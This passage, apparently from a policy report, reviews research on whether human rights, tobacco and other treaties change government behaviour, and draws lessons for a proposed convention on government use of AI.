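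Treaties may need more time in repressive countries. Several early studies looked for an effect in the year of ratification or the year after, a harsh test for an agreement meant to work by training officials and changing minds. Hathaway counted the years since ratification, which allowed more time for an effect but assumed steady progress. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, allowed for the possibility that progress comes late and unevenly.

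The study covered 182 states from 1976 to 2003 and focused on those already repressive when they ratified either the Convention against Torture or the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A state counted as repressive if it scored 3 or higher on a five-point scale based on Amnesty International's reports, where 3 meant that political imprisonment was extensive and political murder was possibly common. Repressive states were just as likely to join as states that protected people reasonably well, and by 2003 almost every state of both kinds had joined at least one of the two treaties.

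Joining mostly made no difference to the worst abusers, even many years later. Neumayer (2005) found that treaties did more good in democracies and in countries with a strong civil society, but according to Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, those conditions did not explain how the most abusive governments behaved. Giving the international bodies more legal authority did not help much either. This differs from the earlier claim that ratification can make matters worse. A treaty that has no effect on a torturer wastes some diplomatic effort, but it does less harm than one that shields him.

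### Matching similar states

A statistical model can mislead when ratifiers and non-ratifiers are very different. If nearly all wealthy democracies have joined a treaty, for example, there is little data on how one would behave outside it, so the model's estimate rests largely on assumptions. Matching can reduce this reliance on assumptions. The researcher pairs each ratifier with a non-ratifier that is similar in wealth, population, conflict and form of government, and drops states that have no reasonable counterpart.

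In 2010, the political scientist Daniel Hill used matching to compare states that had ratified human rights treaties with similar states that had not. Ratifiers of the Convention against Torture still had worse records. That seemed to strengthen Hathaway's finding, because one obvious explanation for it had failed. But matching can only account for differences that someone has measured. Two countries under military rule may have the same income, population and level of conflict, while only one of their governments wants to regain international respectability. That difference could affect both whether they ratify and how they treat prisoners.

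In 2013, Yonatan Lupu, another political scientist, found a way to estimate some of that missing attitude. He borrowed a technique from the study of legislatures, where researchers place politicians on a map based on their votes. Members who nearly always vote together sit close to each other, even if nobody knows their private opinions. Lupu treated a decision to join a treaty like a vote. He used each state's record across many treaties to estimate its general preferences, and from these how likely it was to join the Convention against Torture. He then compared states that had joined with states that had been about equally likely to join but had not.

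Lupu found no significant difference in torture and related abuses between states that ratified the convention and states with similar preferences that did not. This suggests that at least part of the earlier association between ratification and worse abuses came from the kind of state that joins.

A government's preferences about treaties in general are only a proxy for how it plans to treat people in police custody. A state might join nearly every treaty on trade, shipping and the environment while its interior ministry treats detainees as it did before. Matching states on treaty preferences is better than matching them on wealth and population, but it can't account for a decision that a government makes about torture alone.

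### Secure and insecure leaders

An average effect near zero can also conceal opposite effects in different countries. Courtenay Conrad and Emily Hencken Ritter argued that ratifying a treaty against torture can increase or reduce repression, depending on how secure the leader is. Ratification encourages people to organise and make demands, and a frightened leader may respond with more repression. It also makes lawsuits over abuse more likely, at least where courts are effective, which gives the leader a reason to hold back.

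Invented numbers can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose a leader values staying in office at 100 and losing a major case over torture at -20. Ratification raises the chance of losing such a case by 15 percentage points, so torture now carries an extra expected legal loss of 3. The protests that follow ratification are dangerous for an insecure leader, and repressing them raises the chance of staying in office by another 3 percentage points. This gain is worth 3, which cancels the extra legal loss, so the leader's conduct does not change. A secure leader has little to fear from the same protests. Repression raises this leader's chance of staying in office by only 1 extra percentage point, worth 1, which is less than the extra legal loss, so the leader has reason to torture less.

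The data on the Convention against Torture fitted this pattern. Conrad and Ritter found that joining the convention had no effect where leaders were insecure, but led to better treatment of people where leaders were secure. The finding is slightly uncomfortable because a dictator with a loyal army may be very secure, while a democratic president facing a close election is insecure. The argument also depends on courts that leaders have some reason to fear, and on victims who can prove what was done to them in secret.

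For government AI, the theory would predict that governments show the least restraint when they are in political danger. A government that expects to fall if demonstrations grow has a strong reason to identify the demonstrators, whatever treaties it has signed. That is also when it can most plausibly describe its surveillance as national security.

### Monitors who look harder

All of these studies depend on reports by outside monitors, whose methods and standards have changed. Fariss (2017) argued in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* that these changes hid real improvements in how governments treated people. Over several decades, human rights organisations gained staff, local contacts and access to places that had been closed to them. They looked harder for abuse and in more places, and they began to count acts that earlier monitors might have passed over, such as rough handling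 during an arrest. A police force that behaved the same way in 1980 and 2010 could therefore receive a worse score in 2010.

Ratifications accumulated during the same decades, and the two trends together can create a false association. Imagine 100 identical countries, each with 100 cases of torture every year. In 1990, monitors discover 20 of the cases in each country, and in 2010 they discover 60. Suppose that 25 countries had ratified the treaty by 1990 and 75 by 2010. If a researcher pools the two years, the average number of recorded cases among ratifiers is

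(25 × 20 + 75 × 60) / 100 = 50.

Among the countries outside the treaty it is

(75 × 20 + 25 × 60) / 100 = 30.

Ratifiers appear to torture far more, although every country behaved identically throughout. This false difference can easily hide a real one. If ratifying had cut torture by a tenth, the ratifiers' average would be 45 instead of 50, and the treaty would still look harmful.

Comparing countries within a single year would solve the problem in this example, because the monitors were equally strict with every country. Real monitors are less consistent, and may have gained access to some countries much sooner than others. A researcher who wants to follow one country over time also has to compare different years.

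Fariss dealt with this by treating a government's real respect for human rights as a hidden quantity that many imperfect measures reflect. Some measures are scores based on annual reports, which are written to the standards of their day. Others are records of mass killings and executions, which researchers revise as new evidence emerges, so figures from different decades are more comparable. His model keeps the meaning of the killing records fixed and lets the meaning of the report-based scores shift from year to year. If the reports on a country get worse while the killings do not, the model attributes some of the deterioration to stricter reporting.

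With the corrected scores, ratifying human rights treaties was associated with greater respect for rights, the reverse of the pattern that had puzzled researchers since Hathaway. The result held when Fariss changed his measures and models. This does not prove that the treaties caused the improvement, because correcting the scores does not remove the selection effect. Stricter reporting may not explain all of the older findings, because Hathaway's model already included a time trend, which should have accounted for a steady tightening of standards that affected all countries alike.

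In 2018, David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov argued that Fariss's model, which produced the corrected scores, gave great weight to rare mass killings and very little to common abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. To test this, they replaced all the data on the common abuses with random numbers and ran the model again, and it produced the same improving trend. When they allowed every measure to have a similar influence on the scores, they found no improvement in human rights.

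Fariss replied in 2019 that Cingranelli and Filippov had misunderstood where the standard changes. They had focused on how academics turn published reports into numbers, and those coding rules can stay constant for decades. In his view, the standard changes earlier, when monitoring organisations decide what to investigate and record. He also used simulations to defend the conclusion that practices had improved.

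Fariss is surely right that a constant coding rule cannot correct for reports that have become more thorough. But the random-number test seriously weakens the case for using his scores to study torture in particular. If a government stops massacring villagers but goes on torturing suspects, its score would rightly improve, even though the suspects are no better off. The corrected scores make it much harder to argue that the Convention against Torture does harm, and they offer modest evidence that ratification is associated with less state violence. They can't show how much torture has declined, because nobody has a count of torture that is independent of the monitors.

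### Reports to an expert committee

After ratifying the treaty, a state is supposed to report to the Committee against Torture for as long as it remains a member. The first report is due within a year and later ones every four years, though many arrive late. The committee's ten members serve as independent experts, not as representatives of their governments. They read each report alongside "shadow reports", which give campaign groups' own accounts, then question a government delegation and publish their conclusions.

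In 2019, Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons used their own data on the reports states had submitted to study the reporting and review process, and found that it was associated with less pervasive torture and inhumane treatment. They attribute this mainly to domestic politics. When a government's report comes up for review, local groups prepare shadow reports, newspapers cover the hearing, and members of parliament discuss anti-torture law. The experts in Geneva have no power over a police chief, but the review gives people at home information and an occasion to use it. In a 2020 article, Creamer and Simmons found evidence that officials learned from the process and that it contributed to the development of law.

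This is the most encouraging evidence in the case for anyone who hopes that weak treaties can work, since most of them rely on reporting. But governments have considerable control over whether and when they report. One that has started to reduce abuse in its prisons has less reason to delay, so improvement may lead to reporting as well as result from it.

The AI convention also relies on self-reporting, but its Conference of the Parties differs considerably from the Committee against Torture because its members are governments. A diplomat who asks a sharp question about another country's welfare algorithm may face one in return, and nobody has the permanent job of tracking governments' earlier promises. If the Conference keeps the reports confidential, campaigners and journalists will be unable to respond to them, and the domestic effect that Creamer and Simmons describe would be very unlikely.

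The Conference could work much more like the committee without any change to the AI convention. It could publish the reports, invite shadow reports, use its power to hold public hearings, and ask outside specialists to prepare the questions. The AI convention would still lack several of the torture treaty's tools. A party to the Convention against Torture can let individuals bring complaints to the committee. The committee can also open a confidential inquiry when it receives reliable signs of systematic torture, unless the state opted out when it joined. A 2002 protocol also lets international experts and national bodies visit places of detention in the states that accept it.

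The Council of Europe has its own convention for preventing torture, under which a committee visits prisons and police stations. Hathaway nevertheless found no significant relationship between ratifying it and a country's torture score. The scores cannot show whether the visits achieved little in the years she studied or prevented some abuse while bringing more of the remaining abuse to light.

### Secret torture and secret software

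People who have been tortured know it, and survivors can talk to a lawyer or a journalist or be examined by a doctor. Relatives notice when someone does not come home. Monitors build their reports from such accounts, and every way the Convention against Torture might work, from lawsuits to shadow reports, begins with somebody who is able to complain. But a traveller whom an intelligence agency's model has rated as a threat may notice only a long wait at the airport. Even if thousands of people have the same wait, they have no obvious reason to connect it with software or with each other.

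In other respects, software is easier to investigate than torture. An interrogator who keeps a prisoner awake for days may leave no physical trace, but an AI system normally has a contract, a budget, training data and a log of the people it has scored. An auditor with access to the log could count those people exactly, which nobody has managed to do for victims of torture. The difficult part is getting access, and the AI convention's duty to document systems would help with a welfare office or a city police force, but not with an intelligence service that the government has exempted.

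Governments may also control their software better than they control their police. Torture continues after a sincere ratification partly because thousands of officers have to change their habits, often out of sight of the ministry that signed. A minister can have a risk-scoring model switched off everywhere in an afternoon, and can have it switched on again just as quickly without most of the staff knowing. A treaty that persuaded the minister could therefore affect AI faster than it would affect torture. If the minister saw the treaty as only for show, there would be fewer potential whistleblowers to expose this.

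Fariss's problem will be worse for anyone measuring the AI convention's effect. Few organisations have much experience investigating government algorithms, so they are likely to become far better at it over the next ten years. Recorded misuse would then rise nearly everywhere, and probably fastest in countries that set up the independent oversight bodies the convention requires. A researcher who only counted scandals in 2036 might conclude that joining the treaty had made governments worse. To avoid this, researchers would have to examine the same kinds of system in the same way at regular intervals, starting before most states have ratified, and include some countries that never intend to join. That is feasible now for welfare and policing systems, but for systems that a state does not admit to having, researchers would have to rely on leaks, court cases and the occasional parliamentary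 inquiry. The number of these depends at least as much on how open the country is as on what its security services do.

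## The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights: violations that courts can see

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids torture and arbitrary killing, which governments usually hide. It also protects freedom of speech, religion, assembly and association, which governments often restrict openly. The UN General Assembly adopted the Covenant in 1966, it took effect in 1976, and by November 2004 it had 154 parties. Its enforcement is weak because governments report to a committee of experts that cannot compel them to do anything, and individuals can complain to the committee only if their government has accepted a separate protocol.

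The Covenant covers both censorship and secret killings, so it allows a comparison that the Convention against Torture does not. If a weak treaty works by helping people prove that their government violated it, then states that ratified the Covenant should improve more on censorship, which is easier to prove, than on secret killings.

### Proof that a court can use

Lupu, whose work on torture had compared states with similar treaty preferences, tested this idea in *Best Evidence* (2013). He argued that independent national courts, which many scholars expected to enforce human rights treaties, can do little for a plaintiff who has no proof. A court's ability to enforce a treaty therefore depends on how hard it is to obtain evidence that the court will accept, and on how strong that evidence has to be.

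When a ministry closes a newspaper, it normally issues an order. The editor has a copy, readers notice, and the judge only has to decide whether the law allowed it. But when the police make someone disappear, they hold whatever records exist, the witnesses are afraid, and the victim may be dead. If an officer is criminally tried, the prosecution must also meet the highest standard of proof.

Lupu studied states that had ratified the Covenant, using data from 1981 to 2007. Where courts were independent, ratification was associated with greater respect for freedom of speech, association, assembly and religion. He found no significant reduction in torture, killings or disappearances.

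Other research supports parts of this argument. *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2012) cites work by Geoff Dancy and Kathryn Sikkink that links specific treaty commitments to much more human rights litigation in national courts. Earlier work by Sikkink and Hunjoon Kim linked such litigation to better practice. Judges have also used the Covenant directly. For example, Namibian courts have consulted it in discrimination cases, and Russian courts have used it in unlawful detention cases.

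A practice that normally takes place in secret can still come before a court if the government admits to it. In an Israeli case about interrogation, the Supreme Court ruled against several of the security service's methods. The government had defended the methods as lawful, so the judges did not have to establish whether interrogators used them.

Lupu's negative result calls for some caution, because torture scores miss much of what happens in secret and could miss a real decline. Open restrictions may also be easier to end. A president can lift a newspaper ban with one signature, while stopping beatings in police stations takes years of training and discipline. The pattern Lupu found could therefore reflect how hard it is to comply as well as how hard it is to prove a violation.

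### Motive and means

A court can act only if someone brings a case. Simmons (2009), in *Civil Rights in International Law*, offers a theory of when people will do so or put other pressure on their government. She accepts that foreign governments have little reason to enforce human rights treaties, but the people whose rights are at stake have a strong one. In her theory, their willingness to organise depends on the expected value of mobilising, which combines how much they value the right with how likely they are to win it.

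Some invented figures show why she expects treaties to have the most effect in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. In a stable democracy, people already have most civil rights, so one more may be worth only 2 to them, but they have an 80% chance of winning it, which gives an expected value of 1.6. In a stable autocracy, the same right is worth 10, but the chance of winning it is 5%, so the expected value is 0.5. In a country between the two, a value of 6 and a 50% chance give an expected value of 3.

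Ratification can raise either the value of the right or the chance of success. It can teach people to see something as a right that their government has accepted, which matters most where they had few rights before. It also gives them a legal argument, which is most useful where courts are reasonably independent. If the chance of success in the democracy rises to 90%, the expected value increases by only 0.2. If the value of the right in the autocracy rises to 12, the expected value increases by 0.1. In the country between them, both can rise, say to 7 and 60%, and the expected value increases by 1.2.

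Simmons tested the theory on religious freedom. In her data, each country was classed each year as either free or restrictive. Restrictive countries included those whose officials arrested clergy or banned attempts to convert people. To reduce the selection effect, she first used factors that she thought had no direct influence on religious freedom to predict whether a state would ratify the Covenant. These included how many states in its region had ratified and what its ratification procedure required. She then used this prediction in place of the state's actual decision, and gave each country its own baseline.

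Among transitional countries, ratification was associated with an 11% increase in the average religious freedom score. Across all countries, the association was positive but statistically significant only five years after ratification. Stable democracies showed a slight deterioration that could easily be due to chance, and the estimate for stable autocracies was too imprecise to support any conclusion.

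The effect on fair trials was weaker. In the 55 countries that Simmons counted as transitional, ratification was associated with somewhat fairer trials, but she could be only 91% to 92% confident that this was not due to chance. Five years after ratification, the effect was no longer visible. This fits poorly with a theory about mobilisation, because campaigns and lawsuits take time and their results should grow.

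Simmons explains the difference between the two rights partly by how easily people can monitor them. Religious communities are already organised, and believers know when the police have closed their place of worship, but most citizens never deal with a criminal court. She also expects treaties to work better when a central authority commits the violation. A national ban on a faith is a single policy, whereas unfair trials can result from the habits of hundreds of judges and police officers.

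Her category of transitional countries includes any country that had some experience of democratic government after the Second World War but was not a stable democracy throughout. A country that was briefly democratic in the 1950s can therefore be in the same group as one that held its first free election in 1990. The 11% is an average across very different places, so a campaigner can't learn much from it about any one of them.

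### Women's rights and the case of Japan

Simmons later applied the same theory to other treaties, including the UN convention on discrimination against women. She measured women's rights by the ratio of girls to boys in primary school, the ratio of women to men in public employment, and access to modern reproductive health care. *Mobilizing for Human Rights* reports that women's rights improved by several measures after ratification, again mainly in countries between stable democracy and stable autocracy. Ratification was associated with better practice for seven of the 13 human rights agreements she tested.

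Japan was one of Simmons's case studies. It ratified the women's convention in 1985, the year its parliament passed an Equal Employment Opportunity Law. The law at first only asked employers to try to treat women equally in hiring and promotion. In 1997, parliament amended it to prohibit discrimination in both. Simmons notes that women also took employers to court over discrimination.

Japan had been a stable democracy for decades, so on her theory the treaty should have made little difference there. The likely explanation is that the type of government is only a rough guide to whether people have a motive to organise. Japanese women could vote and publish freely, but they were not treated equally at work, so they had much to gain.

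The same may be true of government AI. Even in old democracies, citizens often have no established right to know that an algorithm scored them. Simmons's finding that treaties do little in stable democracies may therefore not apply to the AI convention, even though most of its signatories are democracies.

### Democracy, civil society and legislatures

Neumayer found that treaties generally do more good in democracies and where civil society is strong, which differs slightly from Simmons's finding. His model assumes that a treaty's effect rises or falls steadily as a country becomes more democratic, so it could not easily detect an effect that is largest in countries partway between autocracy and democracy. Simmons could detect such an effect because she divided countries into groups, but her estimates are less precise because each group contains fewer countries.

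Neumayer and Lupu also reached almost opposite results on the Covenant itself. When Neumayer compared countries with themselves over time, ratification had no effect on civil rights at any level of democracy or civil society. The expected pattern appeared only when he dropped the separate baseline for each country, which let differences between countries influence the result. But with either method, ratification was associated with better conduct on political imprisonment, torture and killings in more democratic countries.

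Neumayer and Lupu probably disagree partly because they measured civil liberties differently. Neumayer used an index that combines freedom of expression, association, the rule of law and personal autonomy in a single score from 1 to 7. If a government allowed more protests while its courts got worse, the score might not change. Lupu looked at the freedoms separately. This difference does not explain why Neumayer found an effect on hidden abuses and Lupu did not. The evidence that treaties work better on visible violations is therefore less consistent than it appears from Lupu's article alone.

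Neumayer's findings were more hopeful for the separate protocol that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. When he compared each country with itself over time, accepting the protocol was associated with greater respect for civil rights, though the association weakened as countries became more democratic. Most states that had accepted the protocol were democracies, so he had few non-democracies on which to base this finding.

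Neumayer also studied emergencies, when the Covenant lets a government formally suspend some of its duties, and found that violations increased. He treats this as indirect evidence that the treaty matters, because a government that thought its promises were meaningless would not bother to suspend them. He could run this test only because governments have to announce a suspension. The national-security exemption in the AI convention requires no announcement, so researchers will not be able to repeat the test there.

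Legislatures can restrain a government without waiting for a victim to sue. In a 2015 article, Lupu found that countries complied better with the Covenant when their legislatures had more veto points, meaning parties or chambers that can block the executive. A president who wants to outlaw an opposition group may need a new statute, and a ratified treaty gives reluctant legislators a reason to refuse. The more groups whose consent the president needs, the more likely at least one is to object.

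A parliament could use this power over AI before anyone is harmed, for instance by refusing to pay for live facial recognition, but only if it knows about the plan. A ministry must explain its plan to legislators if it needs a statute to match faces in public, but it may never have to mention a scoring tool that it buys from its general software budget.

### Telling voters about a treaty

If treaties work through domestic pressure, learning that a policy violates a treaty should change some people's opinion of the policy. Researchers can test this in a survey by describing a policy to everyone, telling a randomly chosen group that it violates a treaty, and comparing the two groups' answers. Random assignment avoids the selection effect.

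Between 2005 and 2011, Simmons asked well-informed opinion leaders in the United States and Colombia whether their government should follow rules against the psychological abuse of detainees even if this made it harder to collect intelligence. Half of them also read that the Convention against Torture outlaws such abuse and that their country had ratified it. Those who read this were more inclined to say that their government should follow the rules.

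Geoffrey Wallace asked American adults about torturing captured fighters who might know of future attacks. Support for torture was 6% lower among those he told that it would violate international law. Adam Chilton, a legal scholar, chose to ask about solitary confinement in American prisons, where respondents had no reason to fear that a foreign enemy would retaliate. To check whether the treaty itself made the difference, he told some people that solitary confinement violates prisoners' human rights, and others that it violates human rights treaties the United States has signed. Appealing to human rights in general had no effect, while mentioning the treaties made people roughly 4% more likely to support reform.

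In an experiment in Pakistan, about 600 people gave their views on four reforms that the women's convention's expert committee had recommended. Support was higher among those who learned that the United Nations had proposed them. This is useful evidence from outside the United States, but it concerns the UN's influence, and people might react differently to a treaty their own government had ratified.

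Emilie Hafner-Burton and two colleagues asked experienced staff of non-governmental organisations how much harder their work would be without the Covenant, which is binding, or without the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is not. The staff thought losing either would hurt, but losing the Covenant would be worse, mainly because suing governments and holding them to account in other ways would be more difficult. Their answers were informed by experience, but they were still opinions about a hypothetical situation.

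Chilton notes several limits to such experiments. Nearly all used American respondents, whose attitudes to international law may be unusual and who live in a stable democracy, the kind of country where Simmons found little effect. People may also act differently from how they answer a survey, and a change in opinion need not change policy. In one study, information about international law made Americans more willing to support government sanctions against Myanmar over forced labour, but no more willing to boycott its goods. Chilton recommends more experiments in countries that have recently moved towards democracy, and field experiments that measure what people do.

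### Might the same states have improved anyway?

The most obvious rival explanation for Simmons's results is democratisation, since a new government may ratify the Covenant and reopen churches for the same reasons. Simmons tried to guard against this by controlling for changes in government and leaving out rights that are almost the same thing as democracy, such as the right to vote. Trials got worse in the year after a move towards democracy, so democratisation cannot easily explain why they improved after ratification.

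Simmons's method for predicting ratification is more open to doubt. It relies partly on how many states in the region have ratified, and assumes that this number affects religious freedom only through a country's own ratification. But political change often spreads across a region. In eastern Europe after 1989, neighbouring countries joined institutions, rewrote constitutions and relaxed controls on religion at about the same time. The problem is greater for fair trials. A common-law tradition may itself make trials fairer, so Simmons could not use it to predict ratification in that test. She had to depend almost entirely on regional ratification, though she reduced the problem somewhat by controlling for the region's average trial practices.

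Foreign donors and national constitutions are rival explanations too. Governments that received more aid relative to their economies tended to relax restrictions on religion, perhaps because donors asked them to. Most constitutions already promised religious freedom by 1986, according to a study that Simmons cites, though very few governments kept the promise satisfactorily. A court that rules for a minority faith may rely on the constitution and mention the Covenant only in support.

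Lupu's comparison between rights is some evidence against these alternatives. If ratifying governments had simply decided to behave better, we would expect them to reduce secret violence as well as censorship. But a reforming government might begin with the easier changes, and if monitors look harder for torture over time, their reports could hide a decline in it, as the dispute over Fariss's scores suggests.

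Together, the studies make it plausible that the Covenant modestly reduces violations that people can see, in countries where they can safely complain. They are weaker evidence of how much of the improvement the Covenant itself caused, because by 2004 few states remained outside it for comparison, and those few were unlikely to be typical.

### Notice and records

For government AI, the theory implies that people must be able to find out that an agency used a system in their case and obtain records of what it did.

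Each requirement limits the value of the other. As a hypothetical example, suppose a city's fraud model wrongly flags 1,000 families. If 5% of them find out about the model, and a fifth of those can get its records, only 10 families could sue. Giving records to everyone who asks would raise the number to 50. Telling every family about the model, without improving access to records, would raise it to 200. Where hardly anyone knows about a system, better access to its records will help very few people.

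Once someone has proof, government AI could be easier to correct than many human rights violations. It meets one of Simmons's conditions because a ministry can run the same model in every local office, so a successful case about one family's score can expose a fault that affected thousands of others. But government AI often fails her other condition, because outsiders can rarely monitor it.

The AI convention lets each party decide when to inform affected people, so a government that wanted the treaty to work through its courts would have to set those rules in national law. It could require agencies to state on each decision when an algorithm contributed to it, and to hand over the relevant records on request. A public register of government AI systems would also help campaign groups challenge a system without first finding someone it had harmed.

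Courts can also make violations easier to prove. In 1994, a year after India ratified the women's convention, petitioners asked its Supreme Court to make the government show what it was doing to end discrimination in family and other personal laws. According to Simmons, the cases effectively forced the government to explain how far it had complied. A judge could ask a benefits agency for the same kind of account of its fraud model, so a family would not have to reconstruct the software from outside.

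## The tobacco and ozone conventions

The tobacco and ozone framework conventions are easier to judge than human rights treaties because researchers can count the cigarettes and refrigerant gases that companies make and sell, but can't agree on how much torture there is. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention has relied on reporting and national law since 2005, much as the AI convention would. The ozone convention started with vaguer duties, but within a few years its members had added cuts with deadlines and trade restrictions.

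### What the tobacco convention requires

Governments adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in May 2003, and it took effect in February 2005. Some of its duties are precise. Within three years of becoming bound, a party must require health warnings that cover at least 30% of the main faces of a cigarette packet. Within five years, it must ban all tobacco advertising, as far as its constitution permits. It must also protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places.

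The convention is much weaker on tax, although higher taxes reduce smoking more than any other measure. It recognises each party's right to set its own taxes, and says only that parties should "adopt or maintain, as appropriate" measures that may include higher taxes. The AI convention also uses "adopt or maintain" for most of its duties.

The tobacco convention has no penalties. Parties report regularly to a Conference of the Parties. Those that disagree over the text negotiate, or use arbitration if both have accepted it. A government that leaves cigarette posters up may face awkward questions at a meeting and complaints from its own doctors.

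### Cigarette consumption after 2003

World cigarette consumption per adult fell after countries adopted the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003, but it had been falling since about 1985, so the decline alone doesn't show that the treaty worked. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) tested whether consumption fell faster after the treaty, using data from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries that together smoke more than 95% of the world's cigarettes. The treaty bound 181 countries by 2019 and may have influenced the rest, so the study had no clearly unaffected group for comparison and instead compared global consumption after the treaty with the earlier trend.

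They first used interrupted time series analysis, which extends the trend from before an event and checks whether the real figures later depart from it. They applied it to the year-to-year change in consumption. If the average adult smokes 1,500 cigarettes one year, 1,480 the next and 1,455 the year after, the analysis uses the changes, -20 and -25. A successful treaty should make these changes more negative, either in one step or gradually.

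Neither happened. If anything, the yearly decline slowed by 24 cigarettes per adult after 2003, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about -1 to 49, so this could be chance. The result was similar with a starting date of 1999, when negotiations began, or the year the treaty became binding on each country.

The second method used a model of each country's cigarette consumption before 2003, based on its economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of development, to predict consumption in the years that followed. By 2008, the average adult was smoking 150 more cigarettes a year than the model predicted. This too was within the range of chance, since only a gap of more than 364 would have fallen outside the model's 95% range.

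The world average hid a difference between richer and poorer countries. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than the model predicted, while those in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. But the time series analysis found no significant change in high-income countries as a group, only in Europe, so these figures are weak evidence that the treaty worked where governments had the means to carry it out. The European Union could also explain the change in Europe, since, as Hoffman and colleagues note, countries joining the EU had to adopt strict tobacco controls. The EU could refuse to admit a country that did not, which is a far stronger incentive than anything in the tobacco convention.

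Rising incomes made cigarettes more affordable in poorer countries, which may explain much of the increase there. Hoffman and colleagues also suggest that stricter rules in rich countries led tobacco companies to move their marketing and lobbying to countries with weaker rules. If so, the treaty could have increased smoking in some countries by reducing it in others. They did not test this, but it is a reason for caution when comparing countries that adopt strict rules with countries that don't.

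### Effective measures under an ineffective treaty

The treaty's measures do reduce smoking. In 2008, the World Health Organization grouped the main ones into a package that includes smoke-free public places, help with quitting, warnings, advertising bans and higher taxes. Hoffman and colleagues cite many national studies in which such policies reduced smoking when fully implemented, as well as a 2017 comparison of 126 countries, by Shannon Gravely and colleagues, that linked the measures to falling smoking rates.

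A treaty can promote effective measures and still have little effect, because many governments would have adopted them anyway and others sign without adopting them. Imagine 100 equal countries and a package of measures that cuts smoking by 20% wherever a government enforces it. Without the treaty, 30 countries would enforce the package, and with it 36 do. The treaty is responsible only for the extra six, so it lowers world consumption by

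6% × 20% = 1.2%.

If the average adult smokes 1,500 cigarettes a year, that is a difference of 18 cigarettes. The model in the 2019 study could not have distinguished even a difference of 200 from chance.

An effect this small could still prevent many deaths. In *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024) give a rule of thumb that, in high-income countries, about one person dies for every million cigarettes smoked. If five billion adults each smoked 18 fewer cigarettes a year, the world would smoke 90 billion fewer, and at that rate each year of reduced smoking would eventually prevent about 90,000 deaths. The null result is good evidence against a large effect of the treaty but much weaker evidence against a modest one.

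Uang, Hiilamo and Glantz reported in 2016 that countries adopted smoke-free laws faster after they ratified the tobacco convention, which suggests that the treaty influenced legislation. Whether it also affected smoking depends on enforcement, and a government with few inspectors can pass a good law and fail to enforce it.

### A more favourable result for young smokers

Paraje and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the treaty as a whole. They looked at smoking among people aged 10 to 24, when most smokers start, and at how many smokers had quit by ages 45 to 59. In 170 countries, not including China, youth smoking fell from 13.3% to 12.5% in the decade before ratification and to 11.2% in the decade after. They estimated that there were 24 million fewer young smokers than earlier trends would have produced, though the 95% confidence interval was 0.4 to 47.6 million. They also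 estimated that two million more people had quit.

The two studies disagree most about which countries improved.

| | Hoffman and colleagues | Paraje and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they measured | Cigarettes per adult | Smokers under 25 and quitting at 45 to 59 |
| Main starting point | The treaty's adoption in 2003 | Each country's ratification |
| High-income countries | Fewer cigarettes than predicted | Youth smoking above the earlier trend |
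| Low- and middle-income countries | More cigarettes than predicted | Youth smoking below the earlier trend |

The findings differ partly because the studies measured different things. When fewer young people start smoking, total consumption falls only slowly, since older smokers smoke most cigarettes. China has about a third of the world's smokers, and youth smoking there rose after ratification, but the 2019 study still found no significant improvement when it excluded China.

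The estimates for young smokers also depend heavily on how the researchers drew the earlier trend. They allowed it to curve, and a curve can rise or fall a long way in ten years. In low-income countries, youth smoking was 8.7% ten years before ratification, 8.6% at ratification and 8.2% ten years later. The study nevertheless estimates a reduction of about 37% in those countries compared with the earlier trend. This seems to imply that youth smoking would otherwise have risen to around 12% or 13%, even though it had hardly changed in the decade before ratification. In high-income countries, by contrast, youth smoking fell faster after ratification than before it but still ended up above the projected curve.

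The findings on tax are easier to believe, because they show up in the raw figures. Only 23 of 160 countries raised the tax share of the price of their most popular cigarettes by at least ten percentage points between 2008 and 2012. In those countries, youth smoking fell from 17.6% to 14.5% in the decade after ratification, while in the others it fell from 11.9% to 10.8%. Paraje and colleagues do not attribute the larger fall to tax alone, since governments that raise it may also do more to help people quit. The treaty leaves taxes to each country, and most parties did not raise them by much, so joining the treaty clearly did not mean taking the most effective measure.

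Averages can also miss ways the treaty helps a particular government. Uruguay required health warnings to cover 80% of each cigarette packet, and the tobacco company Philip Morris brought an investment claim against it, which the company lost in 2016. According to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, the tobacco convention was of "paramount importance" in Uruguay's defence. Uruguay already wanted strict rules, but the treaty made them harder for a company to overturn. A government that restricts an AI product could conceivably use the AI convention in the same way.

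### Pooling studies of 53 treaties

The same research group also reviewed the evidence on whether treaties in general work. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman says his team spent ten years on the review, which it published in 2022. The team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of them reported their results in enough detail to be combined statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

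Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not, on average. The review also compared four treaty mechanisms: transparency (sharing information about what states do), oversight (monitoring states), complaints (hearing grievances) and enforcement (imposing consequences such as fines or expulsion). Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that future treaties in those areas without enforcement "are unlikely to be worth their considerable effort".

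The results for human rights were especially discouraging. The team found no significant effect in the intended direction, and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations of any treaty in the review. Studies linked it to worse human rights practices and more child labour, and found no improvement in health. By contrast, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less child labour. Studies of the Convention against Torture, whose effects have long been disputed, contradicted each other.

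If the review is right, the AI convention has the wrong design, because it relies on reporting and oversight. But the evidence about enforcement is weaker than the conclusion drawn from it. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports how many treaties of each kind had an enforcement mechanism.

| Kind of treaty | Treaties evaluated | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
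| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

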